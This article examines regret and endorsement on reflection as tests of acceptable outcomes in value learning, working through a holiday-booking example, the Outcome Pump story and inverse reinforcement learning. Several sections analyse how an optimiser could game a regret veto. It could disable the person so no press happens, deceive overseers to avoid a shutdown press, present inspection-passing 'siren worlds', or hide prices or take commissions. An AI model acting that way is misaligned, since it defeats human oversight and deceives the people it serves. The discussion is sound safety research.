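# Regret and endorsement on reflection as tests of acceptable outcomes in value learning

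## What it means to judge an outcome by regret or endorsement

Regret and endorsement on reflection are two proposed standards for deciding whether an AI system has served a person acceptably. An outcome passes the no-regret test if the person it affects would not regret it afterwards, and it passes the endorsement test if that person would approve of it after thinking it through. Both standards belong to value learning, the effort to build AI systems that infer what people value from evidence such as choices, statements and ratings. Both rely on the person's own judgment rather than an outside theory of what is good for people, so the result depends largely on the conditions in which the person is imagined to judge.

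*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Alice, a graduate student who asks ChatGPT for affordable summer destinations, looks through booking sites and books a trip. If the assistant also did the booking, Alice might ask for a cheap week somewhere pleasant, and it might pay for a non-refundable week at the seaside. That would match her words, but it would not settle whether the outcome is acceptable. She might be delighted when the confirmation email arrives but miserable once she gets to the beach. She might also stay happy only because she never finds out that the same room was on sale for half the price.

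### Why a learning system needs a standard

Programmers could try to write down Alice's wishes by hand, but Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, doubts that this can work in general, because even small errors in a written goal can lead to bad results. Machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number, so the proposal is that a system should learn the goal from human behaviour. In the ambitious version that Shah describes, the learned goal captures what people care about well enough for the system to do better by them than they could do themselves. A system that only imitated Alice's past bookings would repeat her mistakes.

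Such a system usually learns a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. It then looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that collects the largest total. For Alice, the rule might subtract points for price and hours of travel and add points for sunshine. Small changes to the numbers can have large effects. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that crosses a grid and loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If the agent gained a point per step instead, the best policy would be never to reach the goal.

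Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns rewards from people's judgements. In a common form, a person compares two stretches of behaviour, typically single replies in the case of chatbots, and picks the better one. An algorithm then fits a reward function that makes the observed picks likely. The usual assumption is that the more the first stretch's total reward exceeds the second's, the more likely the person is to prefer it. Training then pushes the model towards behaviour that earns a high learned reward. Gebreegziabher and colleagues object that people often rate a reply before they have acted on it, checked it or met its consequences. Alice, for example, gave her high rating on the day of the booking, so it doesn't reflect what the hotel was like.

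Learning from data does not remove the need for a standard. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that someone still has to decide which data the system should learn from, and to justify that decision. People's choices are a poor guide when they rest on false information, or when poverty or discrimination has taught people to expect little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those shown by choices), informed preferences, interests and values as candidate targets, and notes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

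Anthropic uses the endorsement test in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The document describes acceptable forms of reliance on the model as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and so may endorse relying on the model for it. The passage covers only reliance, and it does not specify when the person reflects or what they know at the time.

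### Five choices

Any usable version of either test has to settle who judges, when, with what information, by which values, and compared with which alternative.

Alice is the obvious judge of her trip. If her parents are paying or a friend is coming along, though, their verdicts may differ from hers, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* leaves open whether only the user should count. The assistant also has to plan the trip before Alice has taken it, so it must rely on its own prediction of her verdict.

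A person's judgment of an outcome can also depend on when they are asked. Gebreegziabher and colleagues followed eight people for two weeks with a browser extension that collected one rating straight after a chatbot conversation and a second when a related email turned up, on average 44 hours later. They obtained both ratings for 71 conversations. Trust ratings changed for 40 of these and fell for 32. Of the five qualities rated, only trust showed a statistically significant shift (p = 0.045). With eight people and five comparisons, this is only weak evidence, and the email was only a proxy for the user having acted on the advice.

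What people regret also depends on how far back they look. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, analysed answers from 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum. Of those who considered the last few days, 58 per cent were more troubled by something they had done than by something they had failed to do, compared with 51 per cent of those who considered their whole lives. The effect is small, and the visitors were naming different events, not judging one event twice. Still, it suggests that people may judge an assistant that acts when it could have held back more harshly soon afterwards than they would later.

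Whether someone regrets or endorses an outcome can depend on what they know. One participant in the browser study had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to her colleagues, and then one of them told her that the policy no longer applied. She had learned a new fact, but her values were the same. A test can limit the judge to what anyone could have known at the time of the choice, add how things turned out, or add facts that the person would never have come across.

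Preference change is a separate matter, because the person comes to value different things. Alice may come home with a new taste for comfort and think worse of the cheap room. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, evaluate the whole course of events by the preferences the person holds at the end of it. They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, so even on a single day Alice's wish for a sea view may conflict with her resolve to stay out of debt. People also don't always have a settled verdict before someone asks for it. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people form preferences in new contexts through reflection and rarely hold them beforehand. If that is right, asking Alice to reflect partly creates the values she then judges by.

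The last choice is what to compare the outcome with. For Kanwal and Tran, dissatisfaction counts when the person would prefer "a readily available revision" of what happened, such as a hotel two streets away. If the comparison were with the best imaginable holiday, nearly every booking would fail the test. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, met a version of this problem when they tried to define what it means for an AI to override a person's reward function. They found no natural default to compare against, so an AI that merely fails to make the person perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, takes a narrower approach. Under its instructions for classifying conversations, a user's regret counts only if the user links it to an action that the AI influenced.

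### Four tests and one booking

Different settings of the five choices give four tests that people easily run together.

| Test | Who judges | When | With what information | By which values | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted regret | Alice, or the assistant's model of her | Before the booking | What is knowable then | Those she will probably hold afterwards | Other bookings on offer |
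| Felt regret | Alice | During or after the trip | The trip as she lived it | Those she holds at that moment | Whatever alternative comes to mind |
| Endorsement after reflection | Alice | Once she has thought it over | The trip, and the reasons for the choice | Those she holds after thinking | Alternatives she has considered |
| Endorsement by an idealised self | A hypothetical Alice | At no particular date | All relevant facts | Those she would hold with full information and clear reasoning | Every option that was open |

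Suppose the coast has fine weather nine weeks in ten, and Alice likes the sea. The assistant predicts that she won't regret the booking, so it passes the first test. Then a storm closes the beach for the week. Alice sits in her room wishing she had gone to the mountain town that was also on the list, so the booking fails on felt regret. A month later she thinks it over and decides she would do the same again, because the odds had been good and the price left her enough for the autumn rent. So the booking passes on reflection. But she does not know that the assistant had found an identical room at half the price and instead booked through a site that pays commission to the assistant's developer. If she had all the facts, she would object, so the booking fails the last test.

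The tests also differ in what they demand of a system. Psychologists distinguish anticipated regret, which people try to avoid when choosing, from the regret they experience after choosing badly, as *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?* explains. Anticipated regret is available in time to stop a payment, but it depends on a forecast. Experienced regret doesn't, but it usually comes too late unless the person can undo the result, as with the regret button on the Outcome Pump, an imaginary wish-granting machine. The idealised self, which comes from philosophical theories of idealised preference, can never be consulted, so a system has to estimate her answer.

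### Regret as a feeling and regret as a number

Alice may feel disappointment as well as regret during the storm. *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard view that regret compares what happened with what a different choice would have brought, while disappointment compares it with a better result that the same choice might have brought. Alice feels regret when she wishes she had gone to the mountains, and disappointment when she wishes for sun. If a no-regret test doesn't separate the two, it will count bad weather as a mistake by the assistant. Remorse is distress at having done wrong. Alice might feel it if she had broken a promise to a friend in order to go, even if the week turned out well.

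The standard view ties regret to free choice and self-blame, so it fits delegated decisions poorly. Alice did not choose the hotel, so on this view she could regret only having handed over the task. The evidence leans against such a narrow reading. Matarazzo and colleagues cite earlier scenario experiments in which regret arose even when a computer had made the decision, although personal responsibility could make it stronger. In their own two experiments, with 336 participants each, people read about a woman facing a career decision. Readers attributed strong regret to her after a bad outcome whether or not she had chosen freely, but after a good outcome only when circumstances had forced her choice. These are judgements about a fictional character, so they are indirect evidence about what people feel. But if real decisions follow the same pattern, Alice could regret a good week because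 the assistant gave her no say in it. A no-regret test would then depend on how the decision was made as well as how the trip went.

In machine learning, "regret" is the name of a quantity and involves no feeling. Knox and colleagues use it for how far behaviour falls short of optimal decision-making. For a single action $a$ in a situation $s$:

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the expected total reward from $s$ onwards under the best available policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows that policy. Regret is zero if no better action was available and positive otherwise. The regret of a sequence of actions is the sum of the regrets of each action.

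This regret can be far from what Alice feels. Suppose a sunny week by the sea is worth 10, a stormy one 0, and a week in the mountains 7 in any weather. With a 90% chance of sun, the sea has an expected value of 9, so booking it has a regret of 9 − 9 = 0, and booking the mountains would have had a regret of 9 − 7 = 2. The storm changes neither figure, but Alice bitterly regrets having a week worth 0 when the mountains would have given her 7. The half-price room is the reverse case. If the reward function counts money, the assistant's regret is positive because it passed up a better action, but Alice feels no regret.

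Knox and colleagues also give a simpler formula for settings without chance, which subtracts the actual result from the result expected under the best policy. For the storm, this gives 9 − 0 = 9. A psychologist would be more likely to call this gap between expectation and result disappointment than regret.

The two meanings of regret nearly coincide in RLHF. Knox and colleagues propose that when people compare two stretches of behaviour, they prefer the one with less regret in the technical sense, not simply the one with more total reward. They tested this on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who compared routes of a delivery van on a grid, and the regret model predicted the choices better. This is some evidence that people can judge the quality of a decision. However, the van's moves involved no chance, so the experiment could not test whether people forgive a good decision that meets with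 bad luck, which is what Alice has to decide about her week in the storm.

### Acceptable as a floor

Both tests sort outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. If Alice would not regret the seaside, the mountains or a week at a lake, the no-regret test gives the assistant no reason to prefer one over the others.

Armstrong (2018), in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, argues for aiming at a floor of this kind. He asks how an AI could turn one person's contradictory values into a single reward function. He thinks past attempts have aimed for too much elegance and produced either tidy theories that ignore vast parts of what humans value or thorough analyses of a tiny part of the problem. He proposes aiming for adequacy, which has two conditions. The reward function must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values. And any strong value, or strong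 view about which values to have, must strongly influence the reward function unless the person's other values point strongly the opposite way. His example is someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. If both wishes are strong, a reward function that drops either one is inadequate, but many compromises between them would do.

Armstrong's conditions apply to reward functions, and applying them to a single outcome takes a further step. For Alice, the first would rule out a holiday that made her lose the flat, and the second would require the booking to respect, say, a firm objection to flying unless there was a strong reason to override it. The first condition also uses the person's current values to judge the outcome, whereas a test of felt regret uses her later ones. If Alice's values change in between, she may later be content with something she would now call a disaster.

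Kanwal and Tran express the floor as a number. They measure how dissatisfied the person is when looking back from her final preferences, and admit only policies that keep this measure within a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. They then rank the remaining policies by an estimate of her well-being. A tolerance of zero rules out the booking if even one improvement, such as a quieter room, was readily available, while a generous tolerance allows the week in the storm. The concepts of regret and endorsement don't determine $\varepsilon$, so whoever builds the assistant has to decide how much dissatisfaction Alice should put up with.

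## Using a person's regret as a veto on outcomes

A floor on acceptable outcomes only matters if something blocks the outcomes below it. One way to block them is to let the affected person veto any outcome she regrets enough to reject. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) tells a story about a wish-granting machine with this kind of veto, in which the veto fails.

### The Outcome Pump

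The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner connects it to a coin and asks for heads, time keeps resetting until the coin lands heads, so the owner only ever sees heads. The pump can't violate the laws of physics, and it breaks down if the outcome is too unlikely. The owner can set different chances of a reset for different outcomes. A 99% chance of a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails shifts the odds of a fair coin to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

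In the story, the owner uses a wheelchair and cannot enter the burning building where his elderly mother is trapped. The pump takes no instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph for it to match to her body, and sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. It always assigns a press of this button a huge negative value and a reset chance of nearly 1, so it almost always resets a future in which the owner is upset enough to press it. He has barely begun to reach for the button when a burning beam crushes him. His mother is now far from the building and nobody has pressed the button, so this future scores very well.

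The button is one more term in the rule that selects futures, not an off switch. The rule favours any future in which the button isn't pressed, whatever the reason. The owner can't remember ever pressing it, but almost no owner would, because time resets after nearly every press. He therefore can't take his lack of any such memory as a sign that the pump is safe.

Forbidding explosions doesn't help him either, because his mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe genie is one that shares all of its owner's standards of judgment. The example is meant to show how complex human values are, and so how much a designer would have to get an AI to want. In a note added in May 2024, he stressed that it is not about an AI and does not imply that an AI would fail to understand those values.

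### The argument for a veto

Yudkowsky doesn't argue for the button, but a plausible argument for one runs as follows.

1. What a person values is too complex to write down in full.
2. She can recognise a bad result more easily than she can specify a good one.
3. If she can reject bad results, most of those that remain will be acceptable.

So the system should let her reject results, and nobody needs to write her values down.

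There is good support for the claim about complexity. The owner of the pump wants his mother alive, unburnt and not traumatised, and he would let the family dog die to save her but would prefer to avoid it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) makes a similar case with an all-powerful genie that enforces a moral theory to the letter. The genie fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience if asked to maximise pleasure, and might painlessly kill everyone if asked to minimise suffering. These examples show that short statements of value leave things out, but they don't rule out a system learning values from data. A present-day chatbot would hardly interpret a request to get someone out of a building as a request to blow it up. A learned model of what the person wants is therefore an alternative to the veto, and the complexity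 of values doesn't settle which is better.

How well people recognise bad results depends on how bad they are. As Yudkowsky observes, someone attempting a rescue wouldn't think of blowing up the building, because people don't consider plans that they would rate as terrible. Hardly anyone would think to forbid it in advance, but anyone would reject it on sight. Smaller departures are easier to miss. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), in which men saw two women's faces for a few seconds and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The choice was trivial, so the experiment doesn't show that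 people would overlook a dead parent, but Alice might well accept a hotel that differs a little from the one she wanted.

Even a person who would recognise a bad result may do so too late. In a 1984 passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote, Minsky warned that people who let a powerful servant choose how to achieve their goals may not discover that it has misinterpreted those goals until they can no longer turn back.

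### Signal, felt regret and warranted regret

The claim that most unrejected results will be acceptable also depends on what the button measures. A press is a regret signal, meaning an observable sign of regret. It can differ from the regret the person feels, and both can differ from warranted regret, which is regret the person has good reason to feel, given the facts and his own values. Variations on the fire example illustrate these differences.

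| What happens | Signal | Felt regret | Warranted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beam kills the owner before he can press | No | None after his death | Yes |
| The beam pins him out of reach of the button | No | Yes | Yes |
| A neighbour dies in the rescue, and he never finds out | No | No | Yes |
| His mother gets out, but avoidable smoke damage kills her ten years later | Not at the time | Not for ten years | Yes |
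| A firefighter brings her out unharmed, and he presses by accident | Yes | No | No |
| She breaks an ankle on the only way out, and he presses because he blames himself | Yes | Yes | No |

A false alarm deprives the owner of a good outcome, but he will at least know that something went wrong. When the signal is missing, a bad outcome stands and nobody may notice. The smoke damage also makes it hard to decide how long the button should stay live. If a press counts only in the first hour, the later death can't trigger a reset, but if it counts for the rest of the owner's life, no outcome is final until he dies and can no longer object.

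A sensor that detected felt regret directly would help the man under the beam, but it would still miss the dead owner and the ignorant one. A system could also lower the sensor's readings by changing what the owner values. Warranted regret covers every case in the table. But to use it, someone has to say which regrets are warranted, and that requires much of the account of the owner's values that the veto was supposed to make unnecessary.

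### The button as a filter and as a target

If missing signals are rare, the harm they do depends on how the system uses the button. Suppose a system has 10,000 possible plans. A hundred are good, and each has a 5% chance of leading the person to press the button, perhaps because they panic. Ten disable the person, who then never presses it. The other 9,890 are bad, and each has a 99.9% chance of leading the person to press it.

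A system can use the button as a filter by picking plans at random and discarding any that draws a press. Assume for now that it can undo the discarded ones, as the Outcome Pump can. The chance that the plan it keeps is a good one is then

$$\frac{100 \times 0.95}{100 \times 0.95 + 10 \times 1 + 9890 \times 0.001} = \frac{95}{114.89} \approx 0.83$$

Without the button, the chance would be 1%, so the veto greatly reduces the risk here. About half of the remaining risk comes from plans that disable the person, and the other half from ordinary bad plans that the person happens not to veto.

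Now suppose the person, the button and the plans stay the same, but the system treats the button as a target and looks for the plan with the lowest chance of a press. Good plans have a 5% chance and disabling plans have none, so it picks a disabling plan every time.

A filter can also fail if too few of the plans it screens are good. If 99 of the good plans were ordinary bad ones instead, leaving only one good plan among the 10,000, the chance of ending up with a good plan would fall below 5%. The owner of the Outcome Pump has a similar problem. He makes explosions far more likely by rewarding distance from the building. He would press the button after almost any explosion, so the explosions that aren't undone are mostly the ones that leave him unable to press it.

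The general pattern is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once someone makes it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of the law, which tend to appear in sequence as optimisation becomes more powerful. The adversarial form, in which something works against the measure, comes last and is the hardest to observe when optimisation is weak. A regret button could therefore pass its trials on weak systems without revealing how it would fail on a strong one.

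Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove a related result about a shutdown button. Their agent maximises its expected score. In a simple case, it gets a score of $v$ if nobody presses the button and $c$ if somebody does. It can also do something manipulative, such as deceiving its programmers, which costs it $\chi$ but lowers the chance of a press by $\delta$. If the chance of a press without manipulation is $p$, manipulation gives the higher expected score whenever

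$$c < v - \chi - \frac{(1-p)\,\chi}{\delta}$$

Suppose $v$ is 10, the cost is 1, and manipulation cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. The threshold is then 7.75, and manipulation is worthwhile if a press scores any lower. Pressing the Regret Button scores a huge negative number. If a press scores too high, however, the agent gains from it and might deliberately do harm to provoke one.

In their simplest model, Soares and colleagues remove both incentives by making the score after a press equal to the best score available without one, so the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Thornley restates the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. A regret veto is harder still, because it is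 meant to steer the system away from outcomes that people would reject as well as to stop it afterwards. The agent would have to care about presses to have a reason to avoid causing regret, and it would then also have a reason to prevent presses in other ways.

### Scoring the regret of an able and informed person

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed that the button stay on by default unless a satisfied owner released it by entering a long password. A dead or pinned owner can't enter a password, so plans that disable him would count as rejected. In the example with 10,000 plans, suppose the owner enters the password for 95% of good plans and 0.1% of ordinary bad ones. A plan that passes the filter is then good about 91% of the time. Even a system that searches for the plan most likely to get the password picks a good one.

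But a single plan certain to trick the owner into entering the password would beat all the good ones. An owner who never heard about the dead neighbour would enter it too, and so would one whose mother was going to die of smoke damage in ten years. The designer could add a penalty for trickery, but Soares and colleagues doubt that such penalties work, because an agent that gains by misleading people will look for ways to do it that don't meet the designer's definition of deception. Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to build a system that searches for such ways, even if the designer expects it to find none.

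A more ambitious repair replaces the button with a score for the regret that the person would feel if he were alive, able to respond and aware of the relevant facts. This would catch the beam, the neighbour and the smoke. But the score depends on a model of the person, which has to predict his reactions to situations he never faces. A powerful search will tend to find plans that the model wrongly predicts he would not regret. Someone also has to decide what counts as being informed, since a table of casualty figures and a film of the fire may produce different reactions. If the model were perfect, the system would already have the person's standards, and on Yudkowsky's view the person would not need to make a wish or veto the result.

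The model may not have to be perfect. Another reader of the essay argued that people mind mistakes least where their preferences are hardest to work out. Someone who wishes for a long life might find it hard to choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance, and would be only slightly displeased if the genie chose wrongly. She would object strongly to being kept alive as a colony of fungus, but that objection is easy to predict. This is a good argument for using predicted regret to enforce a floor, where only serious failures matter. The argument is less reassuring when a system searches hard, because the search may turn up serious failures that the model doesn't detect.

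### Previews and siren worlds

A preview would show the person a forecast of the outcome and let him veto it before the system acts. He would still be alive and able to object, nobody would have to undo anything, and the forecast could cover the ten years after the fire. Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, an AI that acts on what humanity would want if it knew more, includes a veto of this sort by a last judge. The drawback of a preview is that the person judges a forecast instead of judging the actual outcome in hindsight.

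Armstrong tests previews with a thought experiment in which an evil superintelligence designs possible futures for people to inspect, and any future they approve will come about. Its builders have constrained it to be honest at every step, so it can do harm only through its choice of which futures to present. It therefore designs a siren world, which looks irresistible under inspection but contains immense suffering at a level of detail that no inspector will reach. This is possible because any set of checks is much simpler than a whole future.

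If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible futures for the one that does best under inspection may find one even without the evil AI or anyone else intending it. Even if nothing is hidden, the search will favour what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which impress inspectors but may be terrible in every other respect. People in a really good future wouldn't spend their days announcing that they were happy, so that future would lose to one in which they did. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because the search then favours futures that pass those too.

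Armstrong's remedy relies on siren worlds being rare, although he has no way to count them and nobody can search every possible future. An inspector accepts any future that seems good enough, and the system picks one of the accepted futures at random. He expects the result to be good because ordinary acceptable futures should far outnumber the deceptive ones. That might be wrong if AI systems with slightly faulty goals commonly produce futures that only look attractive. He also suggests keeping the options few. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give $2^{25}$, or about 33.5 million, futures, and he thinks a set that small probably won't include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions is to switch on an AI that optimises for approval. By this reasoning, a preview of five hotels should be safe enough for Alice, unless someone chose those hotels because they look good in photographs.

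### Limiting the search

In the example with 10,000 plans, suppose the system draws some plans at random and carries out the one with the lowest chance of a press. With 10 draws, it ends up with a good plan only about 9% of the time, because it usually hasn't found one. The chance of a good plan peaks at about 72% with roughly 240 draws. By 1,000 draws, the system has probably found a plan that disables the person, and the chance of a good plan falls to 37%. By 5,000, it is below 1%. A designer who didn't know how many plans of each kind there were would not know how much the system should search.

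Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits optimisation more systematically. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent. Choosing from the top 1% has an expected cost no more than 100 times that of following the distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, whereas someone who optimised as hard as possible might end up choosing from only bad ones.

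If the system treats all 10,000 plans as equally likely and ranks them by how rarely they lead to a press, the top 1% consists of the ten disabling plans and ninety good ones. A random pick from this group is good 90% of the time, which is better than the result with the filter. But the chance of disabling the person rises from 0.1% to 10%, the full hundredfold increase possible under the guarantee. A pick from the top 0.1% would always disable the person.

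The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such distributions would come from. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results. A rescue from a fire may well be such a situation. A system designed to seek only a good-enough result might also get it by building another system that maximises. A quantilizer avoids this only if the distribution makes that step very unlikely.

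*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) criticises making agents optimise less strongly, because this restricts all their planning and reduces performance too much. It also describes a narrower limit called myopic training, in which developers make no updates based on outcomes beyond a short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) combined myopic training with approval feedback from an overseer, and found that the combination can prevent language models from learning to exploit their reward over several steps. A system trained this way would have less incentive to plan many steps ahead to stop anyone from pressing the button. But it also couldn't learn from regret that arises after the horizon, so the mother's death ten years after the fire would affect training only if the overseer had foreseen it.

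## What regret reveals about a person's values

A system that tries to predict a person's regret needs a model of what she values, and her past regrets are one possible source of evidence. If Alice complains that her seaside hotel stood beside a nightclub, the assistant can conclude that she cares more about quiet than it had supposed, and choose differently next summer. It can learn this even if the week as a whole was acceptable. It is hard to know how much her complaint reveals, because any inference from what people do or say to what they value requires an assumption about how well they choose and how honestly they speak.

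### Behaviour alone does not settle what someone values

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose optimally or nearly so. In the "noisily rational" version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so people usually pick good options and occasionally slip. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a method that models all mistakes as random will infer a preference from a repeated one.

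Even a single choice can be ambiguous. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by two things, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, so it includes all her skill, biases and blunders. Together they produce her policy $\pi$, which is what she does in every situation:

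$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$, which many different pairs of planner and reward function could produce. In fact, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always output that policy.

Suppose Alice always books holidays by the sea and never in the mountains. She may value the sea at 1 and the mountains at −1, and choose rationally. She may reverse these values and be fully anti-rational, reliably picking whatever is worst by her own values. Or she may value nothing and book the sea purely out of habit. Her bookings would be identical in all three cases, and more data wouldn't distinguish them, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

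A cautious policy doesn't solve the assistant's problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret in the technical sense, the shortfall from the best available policy. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. In Alice's case, the worst possible regret is 2, which results if the assistant always books the sea and she hates it. If it tosses a coin each summer, its expected regret is 1 whether she loves the sea or hates it.

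Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits Alice must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. "She wants nothing and does $\pi$" contains very little else, so it is about as short as a description can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function adds only a few symbols, so the explanation in which Alice hates the sea is about as simple as the one in which she loves it. They prove both points for any programming language that can express these operations briefly.

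They also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the description most people would find reasonable is more complex than the silly ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Knowing how a person reasons might reveal what she values when her behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls an opponent who has been betting with great confidence. She may want money and have worked out that he probably holds weaker cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have read his confidence as a sign that he will win. The call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites. Someone who could see whether she reasoned from the cards or from his manner could tell which she wanted, provided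 they knew what each step in her thinking referred to.

A system can still learn the right reward function, but its success depends partly on an assumption about the planner. de Font-Reaulx suggests using prior information about a person's values and beliefs. If the AI already knows that Ben hates anchovies, for example, the can in his basket looks like a mistake. That is sensible, but the AI has to get the prior information from somewhere. Ben's earlier shopping is ambiguous in the same way, and if the AI learned it from his groan when he opened the last can, it is relying on regret.

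### Regret as a normative assumption

Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* (2017) proposes this kind of reliance. A normative assumption is one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that lead to the same policy. No observation can support it, since both pairs predict the same observations. Armstrong therefore treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward function, not as a method for finding a reward function that exists independently.

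The assumption that regret usually reflects what people value works as an extra update. Suppose the assistant gives even odds to "Alice likes the sea and books well" and "Alice hates the sea and books badly". No number of further bookings will shift those odds. Then a mix-up sends her to the mountains, and she says she wishes she had gone to the sea. Under the assumption, the assistant might multiply the odds of the first reading by nine, raising its probability from 50% to 90%. It could get the same result by starting with different odds, although one method may be much easier to compute than the other.

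In Armstrong's example, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone, with 50% probability each. An observer sees the person say "I'm happy with my gift" after receiving the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after receiving the phone.

Four numbers describe what the person might want. The first, $\alpha$, is how much more they value the sword than the phone. The other three measure preferences about speech, because people can also care about what they say. $\beta$ is how much they prefer saying "happy" to saying "unhappy" in general, $\gamma$ is the extra preference for saying "happy" after getting the sword, and $\delta$ is the extra preference for saying it after getting the phone. Any of these numbers can be negative.

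A fully rational person says "happy" after the sword only if $\beta + \gamma \geq 0$, and "unhappy" after the phone only if $\beta + \delta \leq 0$. Together these give

$$\gamma \geq -\beta \geq \delta$$

For a fully anti-rational person, who always says whatever they least want to say, both signs turn round:

$$\gamma \leq -\beta \leq \delta$$

Neither condition mentions $\alpha$. The person didn't choose the gift, so what they said is the only evidence, and by itself it shows only what they wanted to say. Armstrong now adds the assumption that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about reward. Since the person was unhappy with the phone, $\alpha$ must be at least zero. With $\beta$ set to zero and made-up values for the rest, the possibilities look like this:

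| Planner | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | What the person is like | Allowed by the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5 | 1 | −1 | Prefers the sword and says so | Yes |
| Rational | −5 | 1 | −1 | Prefers the phone and lies about it | No |
| Anti-rational | 5 | −1 | 1 | Prefers the sword, tries to lie, and blurts out the truth | Yes |
| Anti-rational | −5 | −1 | 1 | Prefers the phone, tries to say so, and says the opposite | No |

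The assumption rules out everyone who prefers the phone, but not the anti-rational person. It concerns the value of the gift, not how competently the person speaks, and an incompetent liar who loves swords sounds just like an honest person who does.

Armstrong then lets the person affect the chance of getting the sword. Someone who tries to get it and then claims to have wanted it looks rational, while someone who avoids it and then claims to have wanted it looks anti-rational. The person now makes two decisions, what to aim for and what to say, and could be rational about one and anti-rational about the other. But a planner like that takes longer to describe than one that is rational about both. If the person keeps pursuing the things they later say they wanted, the simplest remaining explanation is that they are rational. Simplicity didn't help earlier because an observer could reverse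 the planner and the reward function together with almost no added complexity. The regret assumption prevents this by fixing the sign of $\alpha$.

### When expressed regret misleads

Armstrong doubts that the assumption is a good definition of what people value, mainly because of context. Someone who unwraps a present in front of a beloved but formal relative will probably claim to like it. Someone who sounds unhappy may be talking about a different present. To allow for such cases, a system needs a description of when to trust regret, and that description is likely to be long. Simplicity then helps little, because the system again has to separate real values from a complicated pattern of noise and bias. Armstrong thinks the weaker assumption that stated regret is often correct is still somewhat useful.

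He suggests two ways to find out when regret is genuine. One is to ask people whether regret in a given situation is likely to be sincere, and to assume their answers are right. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with factors as trivial as the order of the questions. The other is to look for signs of real regret in the brain and body. This would help with the polite guest, though a sincere feeling may still be a poor guide to what someone values.

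Armstrong also warns that a system needs other normative assumptions to balance this one, or it will become a regret-minimiser. Such an assistant might hide from Alice the prices of the hotels she didn't book. A reader of the essay raised a different problem, that of a person with "hyperregret disorder" who regrets every choice. Her regret reveals nothing about her preferences, because she would have felt it whatever she chose.

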